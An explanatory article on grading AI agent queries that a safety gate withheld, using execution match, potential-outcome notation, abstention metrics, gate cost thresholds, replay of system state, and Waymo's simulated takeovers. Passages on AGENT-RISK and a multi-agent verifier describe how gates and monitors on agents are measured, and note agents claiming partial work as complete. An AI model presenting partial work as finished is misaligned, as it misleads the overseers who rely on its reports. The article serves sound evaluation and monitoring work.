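# Counterfactual shadow evaluation: grading queries an agent never executed

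## What does it mean to grade a query that was never executed?

Counterfactual shadow evaluation estimates how often an AI system's unexecuted requests would have succeeded had they run. Many AI systems write requests (database queries, web searches, calls to other programs) that never run because a safety rule stops them or the system decides not to proceed. An evaluator later runs those requests on a copy of the live system, where they can't affect anyone, and scores the results with the same procedure used for the AI system's ordinary output.

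An *agent* is a language model, a program that produces text, together with software that lets it call tools, read the results and decide on a next step. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the surrounding software together. A *query* is any request an agent writes whose result depends on running it, such as a database search or a call to a flight-booking service. A poem isn't a query, because a reader can judge it from the text alone. The *draft* is the text of the query as the agent wrote it, whether or not it was executed. The *gate* is the rule, model or person that decides whether to execute the draft or withhold it.

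A *live output* is one that the system executed or showed in real use. A *shadow run* executes a draft offline, without affecting users or the live system. The *grader* is the whole procedure that turns an output into a score. Anthropic defines the word a little more narrowly, as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance", but the score depends just as much on the reference answer, the rule for matching an output to it, the time limit, the pass mark and, if another model acts as judge, that model and its prompt.

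### A thousand questions

Suppose an online retailer gives its staff a database agent. In one month, staff type 1,000 questions in plain English, and for each the agent drafts one query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. A gate executes 700 of the drafts and withholds the other 300.

A common kind of gate is a threshold. In the set-up of *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025), each draft comes with a score, and the system outputs the draft if the score reaches the threshold and abstains if it doesn't. Where the threshold should sit depends on what a mistake costs. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, work this out for questions about hospital records. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding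 an answer to a question that the database can answer earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, delivering it is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is at least zero when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1, 0.8 when λ = 4, and 0.9 when λ = 9. A gate that works as intended can therefore withhold many drafts that are more likely right than wrong. The 300 withheld drafts in the example are not all failures, and nobody can tell how many are from the gate's decisions alone.

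To grade a query that was never executed, the grader needs a definition of success. Comparing the draft's text with that of a reference query is too crude, because an exact text match gives zero to a query that lists the same conditions in a different order, as the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes. Checking that the query runs doesn't help either, because wrong queries often run without errors. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested this on 800 questions from BIRD, a public collection of databases with questions and human-written queries. Whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than chance.

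The usual solution is *execution match*. The grader runs both the draft and a reference query that a person wrote for the same question, then compares the results. If the results match, the draft passes, even if the queries are written differently.

Evaluations differ in what they count as a match. *ReToolSQL* (2026) follows the BIRD convention. It runs both queries on the same database, with a limit of 30 seconds each, and passes the draft only if both return the same set of rows, ignoring order and duplicates. *UniQL* (2026) is stricter, and compares the order of the rows where the query specifies one and the number of duplicates where it doesn't. If a manager asks for the five best-selling products in order, a draft that returns the right five in the wrong order passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Song and colleagues found strict matching too harsh for their agents,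 since it can reject 90 where the reference result is 90.0, so they had a language model judge whether the two results were equivalent.

Execution match also needs a reference query, and *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that questions from real users come without one. The company in the example therefore has to pay an analyst to write a reference query for every question it wants to grade, and we assume it has done so for all 1,000.

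### One withheld draft, from log to grade

Question 412 reads: "How many orders did we ship to Norway in March?" The agent drafts

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE country = 'Norway' AND order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'`

which counts the Norwegian orders dated in March. The gate's score for the draft is 0.71 and its threshold is 0.8, so it withholds the draft, and the employee sees a message that the system can't answer. The log entry holds the question, the time, the draft, the score, the gate's decision and the version of the agent. It holds no result, because there was none.

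Two weeks later, an evaluator picks up the entry. She restores a copy of the database as it stood at the logged time, opens it as read-only so the draft can't change anything, and runs the draft under the same time limit as live queries. It returns 1,284. Then she runs the analyst's reference query on the same copy. The analyst read "ship" literally, so this query counts by shipping date, and it returns 1,251. The results differ, so the grader gives the draft a 0. If the reference query had also returned 1,284, the draft would have scored 1.

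That 0 is the shadow grade of question 412. The evaluator records it in the same table as the grades of the 700 executed drafts, flags it as a shadow result, and moves on to the other 299 unexecuted drafts.

### Why drafts go unexecuted

Question 412 is the easy case, in which a gate or a human reviewer withholds a finished draft. The log then lacks only the result and the grade, and a shadow run can supply both. The system that Song and colleagues built can stop an agent before its first step, partway through, or at delivery. By delivery, the agent has already run its queries and their results are in the record, so the evaluator only has to grade them. If the system stops the agent before its first step, there is no draft.

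An agent that abstains on its own account can leave the same hole. In *Query Carefully* (2025), the model is supposed to return the words "unanswerable question" in place of a query when the database can't answer. The log then holds the question and that marker. To get a draft, the evaluator has to put the question to the agent again with abstention switched off, and what comes back may differ from anything the agent would have written on the day. Some of these questions also have no right answer to find. Song and colleagues call a question answerable only if some SQL query over the database yields the correct answer; for any other question every draft fails, and abstaining was the right thing to do. (GPT-4o, the strongest agent they tested, still committed to an answer on a third of the unanswerable questions.)

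A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models, usually to trade quality against speed or cost. The log holds only the chosen model's response, and perhaps how well it did, because the other models were never run on that request. Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) observe in *RouterWorld* that these outcomes stay missing unless someone replays the requests offline across all the candidates. They did this for their benchmark, running seven models on 53,000 single-turn tasks to get 371,000 responses. Comparing the models' averages in the log requires no replay but can mislead badly. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that if the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse than it is.

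The evaluator has the least to work with when the model has not been released. The log contains real requests answered by an older model, and the new model's drafts don't exist until the evaluator gives it those requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations, cutting them off after a user's message so the candidate model can write the next reply.

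### What "counterfactual" means here

In statistical notation, Y(1) is the success of question 412 if the gate executes the draft, and Y(0) is its success if the gate withholds it. Each is 1 or 0, and together they are the question's two *potential outcomes*. The gate can only do one of these things, so the live log records at most one of the outcomes. The log can record Y(1) for each of the 700 executed drafts. The gate withheld the draft for question 412, so that question's Y(1) is counterfactual, meaning it is what would have happened if the gate had executed the draft.

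The log contains at most one of the two outcomes for each request because Y(0), the outcome when the query is withheld, is not always defined. If the system simply apologises, there is no result to score, so the log contains neither outcome. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies programs that sort inputs into categories and may decline to do so, and it sets Y(0) aside as not meaningful in that case. If withheld questions go to a human analyst, however, Y(0) is whether the analyst got the answer right. The scoring rule that Song and colleagues adopt also defines Y(0), giving 0 points for withholding if the question was answerable and 1 if it wasn't. Y(1) is enough to measure how good the withheld drafts were, but judging whether the gate was right to withhold them also requires Y(0).

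The same notation covers routers. Frauen and colleagues write Y(a) for the outcome under any choice a, where a can be the name of a model. If a router has seven candidate models, each request has seven potential outcomes, and the log records only one of them.

Choe and colleagues work on a harder version of the problem than the one in the example. Their evaluator sees that the classifier declined but not what it would have predicted, as when a vendor keeps the full service behind a paywall. They therefore have to infer the *counterfactual score*, the expected performance had the classifier not been allowed to abstain, from the predictions they can see. The log in the example contains the draft, so an evaluator can run it. But the shadow grade comes from a copy of the database two weeks later, and it equals Y(1) only if the copy behaves as the live database would have and the grader treats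 the result as it would have treated a live one.

### Benchmarks, A/B tests and shadow deployments

Shadow evaluation uses a grader taken from benchmarks, so the two are easy to confuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. BIRD's development set, for example, has 1,534 questions over 11 databases, the same for every agent. The agent's queries reach the database without passing through a gate, and no user is waiting for a reply. The score measures how well the agent does on those questions, which may have little in common with the 300 that one company's gate held back. Anthropic also warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real usage.

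In an A/B test, real users receive the outputs. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes it as testing variants of a model on production traffic, and recommends it as a final step before a new model takes over. The online shop could run one by switching the gate off for a random half of its staff. That would produce live outcomes, including what people did with the answers, which no shadow run can show, but it would also let through the mistakes the gate exists to stop. It wouldn't settle question 412 either, because an A/B test compares the averages of two groups and each question still gets only one treatment.

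A shadow deployment runs a new system beside the live one. According to AWS's *Shadow tests*, the new version receives a copy of each live request, but only the old version's responses go back to the caller, and the operator can either discard the new version's responses or log them for later comparison. Discarding them leaves only operational data such as speed and error rates. If the operator logs them, the usual next step is to compare them with the old version's responses. Finding differences between the two is the main purpose of shadow-testing tools, according to Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*. Comparison alone doesn't grade the responses, because a difference doesn't show which version is wrong, and both versions can return the same wrong number. The logged responses are a good source of outputs for shadow evaluation, which starts when a grader scores them.

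"Counterfactual shadow evaluation" describes this practice but is not an established term, so searching for the phrase will miss most of the relevant work. Statisticians write about the counterfactual score. Engineers use the terms shadow mode, shadow testing or offline replay, and OpenAI's researchers use deployment simulation. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Shadow Scoring System for Cost-Effective LLM Recommendation Experimentation* (2026), uses "shadow scoring" for a language model's ranking of recommendations when the system computes and logs the ranking but never shows it.

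*Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024), a paper from Spotify's search team, distinguishes counterfactual logging from counterfactual reconstruction. *Counterfactual logging* means recording, at the moment of the request, what other models would have returned. *Counterfactual reconstruction* means recording all the inputs so that someone can later work out what any model would have returned, including one that didn't exist at the time. Reconstruction is more flexible but harder to get right, because models, content and business rules all change in the meantime. Question 412 needed some of each, because the draft was recorded on the day and the result, 1,284, was reconstructed later.

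## Why grade outputs that nobody used?

Suppose the grader passes 630 of the retailer's 700 executed drafts. The gate's *coverage*, the share of questions on which the agent's draft ran, is 70%. Its *selective accuracy*, the success rate among the drafts that ran, is 90%. Both figures look respectable, but the live log they come from would be the same however many of the 300 withheld drafts were right. If all 300 were wrong, the gate stopped 300 errors and gave the staff no unnecessary work. If 270 were right, the withheld drafts were as accurate as the executed ones, and the retailer could have done as well by withholding 300 drafts at random.

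A gate can also raise selective accuracy just by stopping more answers. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, point out that a gate that stops every error scores 100% no matter how many correct answers it also stops. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of language models that may decline to answer, addresses this by asking the model for a best guess after each abstention and grading the guess.

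The retailer's evaluator has the drafts already. She runs all 300 and finds 120 correct.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Withheld | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The "Executed" row comes from the live log, and the "Withheld" row comes from the shadow runs. If every draft had run, 750 of 1,000 would have succeeded, so the counterfactual score is 75%. These counts assume that the grader makes no mistakes.

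The gate stopped 180 of the 250 wrong drafts (72%) and 120 of the 750 correct ones (16%). *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a related measure, the *precision* of abstention, which is the share of withheld outputs that would have been wrong. Withholding at random would give a precision equal to the overall error rate, which is 25% here. The gate's precision is 60%, much better than chance, but it still withheld two correct answers for every three wrong ones.

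Several common metrics hide this by implicitly scoring abstentions, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, which gives the retailer's agent 63%. The hallucination rate counts it as a right answer, which gives 7%. Subtracting the hallucination rate from the accuracy scores an abstention halfway between right and wrong, which gives 56%. All three metrics use only the "Executed" row and the total number of questions, so they would be the same whether the 300 withheld drafts were all correct or all wrong.

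### Pricing the gate

Say a correct answer is worth v to the retailer, a wrong one costs c, and a withheld one is worth nothing. With the gate, the month's 1,000 questions are worth 630v − 70c. Without it they are worth 750v − 250c. The gate comes out ahead when

180c > 120v, or c/v > 2/3.

The gate is worth using if a wrong stock figure does as much harm as a right one does good, but it may not be if staff can spot most wrong answers at a glance and lose only a few seconds to them.

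This applies the threshold rule from the previous section, with λ = c/v, to the withheld drafts as a group. The drafts are correct 40% of the time, and λ/(1 + λ) exceeds 0.4 exactly when λ exceeds 2/3.

The retailer might also ask whether the agent is worth having at all. Live results are enough to answer this, because the gated agent beats no agent whenever 630v − 70c is positive, which is when c/v is below 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes the same test as coverage × (selective accuracy − τ), where τ is the accuracy an answer needs to be worth giving. For the retailer that is 0.7 × (0.9 − τ), which reaches zero at τ = 0.9. Shadow grades are needed to show whether the gated agent also beats the same agent without the gate. The retailer should run everything if c/v is below 2/3, keep the gate if it is between 2/3 and 9, and switch the agent off if it is above 9.

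Condessa and colleagues instead assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct one and ρ, between 0 and 1, to a withheld one. The total penalty is then 70 + 300ρ with the gate and 250 without it, so the gate is better when ρ is below 0.6, which is again the precision of abstention. In general, a gate is better than no gate when the penalty for withholding an answer, as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong one, is lower than the share of withheld drafts that would have been wrong. I think this is the most useful way to read the "Withheld" row, since many teams will find it easier to guess ρ than c and v separately.

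Withholding a question can have value if someone else answers it. Suppose an analyst answers the 300 withheld questions and gets 285 right. The agent alone would have got 120 of the 300 right, so crediting the gate with all 285 would overstate its benefit. For systems that hand hard cases to an expert, Choe and colleagues propose subtracting the model's score from the expert's on each case. Here that gives 165 extra correct answers, which the retailer can weigh against the cost of the analyst's time.

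When Song and colleagues let GPT-4o answer hospital-records questions without their monitor, it answered 84% of them and was right on 54% of those. With the monitor set for λ = 1, it answered 55% and was right on 69% of those. Per 1,000 questions, the monitor therefore withheld about 290 answers, of which roughly 215 were wrong and 75 were right, so it breaks even at a c/v of about a third. This calculation is possible because the experiment also graded the unmonitored agent's answers, which a company that logged only the answers its monitor let through could not do.

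### Moving the threshold

Doing better than no gate is an easy standard to meet. The retailer's gate withholds any draft that scores below 0.8, and a different threshold might do better. Suppose the evaluator sorts the 1,000 graded drafts by the gate's score and works out what would have happened at four settings. The last two columns give the total value of the month's answers, in units of v.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among executed drafts | Value if c = v | Value if c = 4v |
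|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 5% | 360 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 10% | 560 | 350 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 16% | 578 | 170 |
| No gate | 100% | 25% | 500 | −250 |

If c = v, the current gate beats having no gate by 60, but it is too strict, since a threshold of 0.6 would beat it by 18. If c = 4v, a threshold of 0.8 is the best of the four settings.

The live log is enough to test a stricter threshold, because every draft that scores above 0.9 has already run. It has no results for the additional drafts that a looser threshold would let through, so an operator needs shadow grades to find evidence for relaxing the gate.

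If the gate's scores were accurate probabilities, the operator could skip the table and set the threshold at λ/(1 + λ), but raw scores can be very inaccurate. In Song and colleagues' calibration data, 44% of the answers GPT-4o-mini delivered had a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were correct. Another 30% scored 0.1 or less, and 23% of those were correct. Song and colleagues could correct the scores because they had graded answers at both ends of the scale. If the gate had withheld all the low-scoring answers, they would have had no grades with which to correct the low scores.

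Plotting the error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* recommends comparing methods by their error rates at the same coverage, or by the area under the curve. At full coverage, the error rate is 1 minus the counterfactual score, which is 25% for the retailer.

Song and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini show how far a cautious gate can move along the curve. The last column is calculated from their rounded figures.

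| Setting | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Correct answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 84% | 48% | about 400 |
| λ = 1 | 38% | 73% | about 280 |
| λ = 4 | 17% | 86% | about 145 |
| λ = 9 | 3% | 95% | about 30 |

The λ = 9 setting has the highest selective accuracy, but it discards more than nine in ten of the correct answers. It may be the right choice when the penalty for a mistake is nine times the reward for a correct answer, but even then the system scored only +0.04 per question, compared with +0.03 for refusing every question, a difference within the noise.

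Condessa and colleagues note that tracing the curve can be impractical because some classifiers have abstention built in and need retraining for each new rejection rate. A human reviewer who approves or rejects drafts without scoring them also has no threshold to adjust. Even with a curve, choosing a point on it requires prices, as in the retailer's table.

### Scoring the agent or scoring the gate

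Choe and colleagues' counterfactual score, ψ = E[S], averages the score S of every prediction, hidden or revealed. In their main example, a buyer compares two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that abstains on some images and a paid version that never does. The buyer wants to know which paid version is better but has seen only the free ones.

The live numbers can mislead this buyer. In one of the paper's simulations, classifier A was right 86% of the time without abstention and classifier B 74%, so A was the better purchase by 12 points. In the live numbers, the choice looked like a trade-off, because A had higher selective accuracy (86% against 81%) but lower coverage (55% against 62%).

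The argument for the score is that hidden predictions often get used in the end. A semi-autonomous car may hand control back to a driver who isn't paying attention, leaving only the car's own predictions to rely on. A hospital may have to use a diagnostic program on scans it would normally refer to a radiologist. An auditor may want to know whether a program that predicts reoffending is biased in the cases it passes to judges. Choe and colleagues also worry about vendors who use abstention to limit their liability. They cite a US road-safety investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they say found 16 incidents where the system handed control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

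The counterfactual score can't help set a threshold because it doesn't depend on one. Choe and colleagues compared two versions of the same image classifier, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. The stricter version had a better selective score and 20 points less coverage, but the counterfactual scores were identical.

Condessa and colleagues' *classification quality* does depend on the gate. It is the share of outputs that were either correct and let through or wrong and stopped. For the retailer that is (630 + 180)/1,000, or 81%. Without a gate it equals the plain accuracy, 75%, so the gate increased the number of right decisions. At a threshold of 0.6 it would be 82.8%. Maximizing it gives the same threshold as the "c = v" column, because it treats a withheld correct answer and a delivered wrong one as equally bad, so a retailer with c = 4v shouldn't use it to tune the gate.

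Each withheld draft that turns out to be correct raises the counterfactual score and lowers classification quality by the same amount. The live log therefore fixes the sum of the two scores, which is 156 percentage points for the retailer, and the shadow grades determine the split. If all 300 withheld drafts had been wrong, the counterfactual score would have been 63% and classification quality 93%.

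Choe and colleagues give an example in which this reverses a ranking. Two classifiers each receive 100 inputs, half easy and half hard. Both answer every easy input correctly, and both abstain on 40 of the 50 hard ones. Classifier A would be right on 80% of the hard inputs and B on 60%.

| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Counterfactual score | Classification quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60% | 97% | 90% | 66% |
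| Classifier B | 60% | 93% | 80% | 72% |

B gets the higher classification quality because more of its hidden answers are wrong, even though A is at least as good on every kind of input. The counterfactual score is the better measure for choosing between A and B, particularly if the hidden answers might be needed later. Classification quality is suited to choosing a gate for an agent that has already been selected, because the agent's hidden answers then can't get worse and the score can rise only if the gate sorts them better.

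### Running the gate in shadow instead

A company can also reverse the design and run the gate in shadow. The gate records what it would have blocked, the actions go ahead regardless, and the evaluator compares the gate's verdicts with what happened. This removes the need to reconstruct results on a copy of the system, but any mistakes the gate would have caught go through unless another check stops them.

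*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. The system coordinates several AI agents, and when an agent claims to have finished a task, a verifier decides whether to accept the claim. Nguyen and Tran also ran a rule-based checker that had no authority over that decision. It checked each claim for problems such as missing evidence, an unclear owner or partial work presented as complete, and labelled the claim safe or risky.

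The checker labelled 1,526 of 2,044 samples safe and 518 risky. Only 2 of the 518 had really been blocked, a precision of 0.39%. Nguyen and Tran kept the checker advisory. With the authority to hold claims, it would have held up a quarter of them to catch those two. If the other 516 were sound, that would be worthwhile only if a bad claim did more than 258 times as much harm as a good one did good. The equivalent threshold for the retailer's gate was two-thirds.

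The paper's other figures look much better. The checker agreed with the final outcome in 1,526 of 1,548 cases (98.6%), and none of the claims it labelled safe turned out to be a false success. It also labelled 1,526 claims safe, but the paper warns that the matching numbers are a coincidence. The 1,548 cases are the samples with a final outcome to compare, which leaves out 496 of the 2,044. If many of those 496 were among the 518 flagged claims, the low precision reflects missing outcomes as well as false alarms.

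The bigger problem is that there were so few real blocks. A checker that labelled everything safe would have missed only two cases in 2,044, so a false-success rate of zero is weak evidence that the checker can detect bad claims. It flagged both cases, but flagging 518 claims at random would catch both about 6% of the time. Nguyen and Tran therefore don't treat two out of two as an estimate of how many bad claims the checker would catch.

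Real use may also be quite different. In a separate log of the main verifier's decisions, only 17 of 1,801 entries came from production, and the verifier had blocked 8 of those. Nguyen and Tran say that a better estimate would need a targeted sample of blocked production cases, judged by people who don't know the verifier's decisions.

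## When does a replayed query show what would have happened live?

The shadow runs put the success rate of the retailer's 300 withheld drafts at 40%. The retailer wants to know what share of the 300 questions the agent would have answered correctly if the gate had let the drafts through. The two rates can differ for four reasons. The evaluator may have sampled an unrepresentative set of drafts, or the grader may have scored some results wrongly. The copy of the database may not have behaved like the live one. And if a draft had run, the agent might then have run a different query before answering.

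Five success rates separate these errors:

- E is the share of sampled drafts that the grader passes after a shadow run. This is the estimate.
- G is the share the grader would pass if the evaluator ran every withheld draft on the copy.
- C is the share of withheld drafts whose results on the copy are correct.
- W is the share whose results would have been correct on the live system.
- L is the share of withheld questions the agent would have ended up getting right live. This is the target.

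The error of the estimate is then

E − L = (E − G) + (G − C) + (C − W) + (W − L).

The brackets hold, from left to right, the sampling error, the grader error, the state error and the draft error. They add up exactly because G, C and W each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The evaluator ran all 300 drafts, so her sampling error is zero, and the example assumes a perfect grader. Suppose six drafts failed only because the copy couldn't reach a currency-conversion service, and the agent would have corrected another 24 after seeing the result of its first attempt. Then E, G and C are 40%, W is 42% and L is 50%. The estimate is 10 points too low, with 2 points from state error and 8 from draft error.

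That is enough to change a decision. With 150 of the 300 right instead of 120, the gate breaks even when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth (c/v = 1). Based on the shadow grades, the break-even was c/v = 2/3, so a retailer with c/v = 0.8 would have kept a gate that was losing money. The errors can also have opposite signs and cancel, in which case the estimate is right by luck and may be wrong next month.

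Sampling and grading can go wrong in any evaluation. State error and draft error come from the replay itself.

### The query the agent would have run

So far the retailer's agent has had one attempt at each question, but many agents get more. If a draft query contains a misspelled column name, the database returns an error, and a live agent can read it, correct the name and run the query again. The log of a withheld question ends with the misspelled draft, so the shadow run fails and the question gets a 0. A live question counts as a success even if the agent needed three attempts, so comparing the two makes the withheld questions look harder than they were.

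The evaluator can reduce this error by letting the agent continue. She passes the shadow result back to the same version of the agent, with the same prompt and the same number of attempts left, and grades the last query instead of the first. She also has to decide whether the gate applies to retries. If the retailer is considering removing the gate, every retry should run. If it is considering lowering the threshold to 0.6, the gate should score each retry and may withhold it too.

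Some gates reject a draft query and tell the agent to try again. The agent then writes its next draft to address the objection as well as the question. For example, an agent told that its query exposes too many customer records may write a narrower one that is safe but doesn't answer the question. The narrower query's grade is weak evidence of how the original would have done.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured how much an agent's reaction to a refusal matters. Their agent did command-line tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, while a second model scored the risk of each command. They logged 7,200 runs, letting every command execute. They then asked how often the agent would do harm, meaning execute a command that broke a stated policy, if a gate refused risky commands and let the agent try something else. They predicted the harm rate for each of two gates and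 compared the predictions with live tests.

| Method | Gate that steps in on 14% of runs | Gate that steps in on 41% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone (range of possible rates) | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treat a refusal as the end of the run | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Delete refused commands, keep the rest of the log | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Rerun from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
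| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The log gives only a range for the live rate because the agent never received a refusal in it. Each of the three shortcuts relies on an assumption about what the agent would do next, and none matches the live rate. For the reruns, Zhao and colleagues had saved the sandbox before every high-scoring command. They restored those states, gave the agent the refusal and let it continue. This brought the prediction within a percentage point of the live rate.

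The difference mattered for approval because Zhao and colleagues had set a 25% ceiling on harm. If refusals had been treated as endings, the gate in the 14% column would have come in just under that ceiling, but it exceeded the ceiling in both the reruns and the live test. The reruns took only 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live.

The retailer has the opposite problem, since its log comes from a strict gate and it wants to evaluate a looser one. Zhao and colleagues' framework treats this case the same way. The looser gate would continue past the point where the log stops, so the evaluator needs reruns, similar cases from the log, or a range.

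An agent can also react to a gate before the gate does anything. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's prompt, the agent gave up on 181 of 400 runs, more than they had predicted from the logs of an agent that didn't know about the gate. If the retailer's agent knows about its gate, it may be writing more cautious drafts than it would without one, and a shadow run can only grade those drafts.

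Changing the model creates a larger mismatch. Zhao and colleagues tested a new model on 99 logged runs and it reproduced none of them, although the old model reproduced them all when given the same inputs and random seeds. A new model therefore has to start each task from the first step.

### Correct queries that don't help

Execution match measures whether a query is correct, but a correct query may not improve the agent's final answer, which is what the user cares about. Suppose a manager asks the retailer's agent whether to reorder a product, and the agent drafts a query for last week's sales. The query may return the right number when the agent already had enough information to say yes. If last week was unusual, that number may even lead the agent to the wrong answer.

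Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, study this for agents that answer questions about images. The agents can call tools that read text, find objects or estimate depth, and a gate decides whether each call is worth making. The value of a call is

P(final answer correct | execute) − P(final answer correct | skip).

Each run's log holds the outcome with the call or without it, but not both. As a substitute for comparing the two, Liu and colleagues made the agent choose an answer from the options immediately before and after each call, then checked whether the call had changed the answer.

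Across 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one and 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one. The other 78.3% didn't change whether the answer was correct. On this measure the tools were barely worth using, though many of the calls may have returned accurate results.

The substitute misses some benefits, because a call may help only several steps later or only in combination with another. To train their gate, Liu and colleagues counted a call as worth making only if it immediately corrected the agent's answer and the run succeeded. They acknowledge that this labels some useful calls as useless. They then tested the gate by using it to control the agent's calls, which doesn't require the missing label. The gate cut calls from 2.73 per question to about 1. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 71.2% when the gate was trained on other kinds of questions, and to 72.5% when it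 was trained on similar ones.

More logs of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for systems where several AI components work in sequence, such as a planner, two solvers, a verifier and a summarizer. As with the retailer's live log, the records of full runs would look the same whether skipping the verifier never hurt the answers or spoiled some of them. Telling these cases apart requires new runs that skip the verifier, or an added assumption about how the outcomes with and without it are related.

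Xu and colleagues got the missing outcomes by rerunning each task with one component left out. The retailer's evaluator can do the same with a withheld draft. From the same saved point, she runs the agent once with the query's result and once with a refusal, then grades both final answers. The two grades estimate Y(1) and Y(0) for that question, but getting both takes roughly twice the computation.

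### Restoring the system's state

The logged draft for question 412 will run on any database with the right tables. But to get the result it would have returned at the time, the evaluator has to restore everything the result depends on.

| What to log and restore | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Data | Two weeks of cancellations and corrections have changed the March orders |
| Clock | "Last week" in a query refers to a different week |
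| Permissions | The evaluator's account can read tables that the employee's couldn't |
| Tool versions | A newer search tool ranks the results differently |
| Time limits and load | A query that would have timed out on the busy live system finishes on an idle copy |
| Random seeds | A tool that sometimes fails does so on a different call |

If the agent has to write new drafts during the shadow run, the list also includes the model, its settings and the way its provider runs it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, using identical seeds (the numbers that start a program's sequence of random draws). None of the four replies they could compare matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on a model they ran themselves. Four replies are too few to estimate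 a rate, but an evaluator using a hosted model shouldn't count on repeating a run word for word.

Starting a replay from a clean copy is easy, but the result can be badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues had one agent work in a sandbox for up to seven steps and a second agent take over from there. The files the first agent left behind changed what the second one did. The second agent did harm in 11.5% of live relay runs and just under 12% of runs started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, compared with 17.8% of runs started in a fresh sandbox.

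Some parts of the state are hard to restore. A draft that changes data, such as one that cancels an order, has to run on a disposable copy of the database. Even then, the copy reflects the gate's earlier decisions. If the gate withheld a cancellation on Monday, the order is still in the copy made on Tuesday. A shadow run on that copy estimates what would have happened if the gate had let through only Tuesday's draft. To find out what a month without a gate would have been like, the evaluator has to replay the month's drafts in order on a single copy, so that each one runs on data that includes the changes made by earlier drafts.

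Queries to outside services are even harder to replay. A supplier's stock-checking service will report today's stock, not the stock on the day of the question, and the log has no reply to a request the agent never sent. The evaluator can invent a plausible reply, but then the grade depends partly on her guess.

### Simulating crashes that a driver prevented

Other people are the hardest part of the state to reproduce, because they would have reacted to an action that never took place. Developers of self-driving cars have dealt with this problem for at least a decade. In road tests, a safety driver can take over whenever she doubts what the car is about to do. When she does, she acts as a gate, stopping the car's next move.

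Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) describes an early attempt to estimate unobserved outcomes by simulating what Google's cars would have done without each takeover. Google found 13 cases in which a car would have hit something, including two in which it would have hit traffic cones. 9to5Google reports that there were 69 takeovers in total and that the car would have been at fault in 10 of the 13 contacts.

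Google's project later became Waymo. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains the company's method in detail. Waymo starts the driving software in a simulator with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover, and lets it drive on for a few seconds. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car overlaps at any point with the recorded positions of other road users.

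An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a crash. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian, and the driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives into it. The person behind would probably have braked. So when the first simulation shows an overlap, Schwall and colleagues replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and rerun the simulation.

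Over 6.1 million miles of driving in and around Phoenix, Arizona, there were 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 were simulated. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Rear-end collisions made up 14 of the real contacts but only two of the simulated ones. Angled collisions, the kind that happens at junctions, made up 14 of the simulated contacts but only one of the real ones. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated. Anyone who looked only at the real contacts would have thought that the cars' main problem was other drivers rear-ending them.

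Schwall and colleagues ran each simulation with the software version that was in the car at the time. Newer software was available, but its developers had learned from these takeovers, so it would probably have looked better than it was. Likewise, if the retailer's engineers have used last month's withheld drafts to improve the agent, the new agent's success on those questions is a poor guide to how it will do on next month's.

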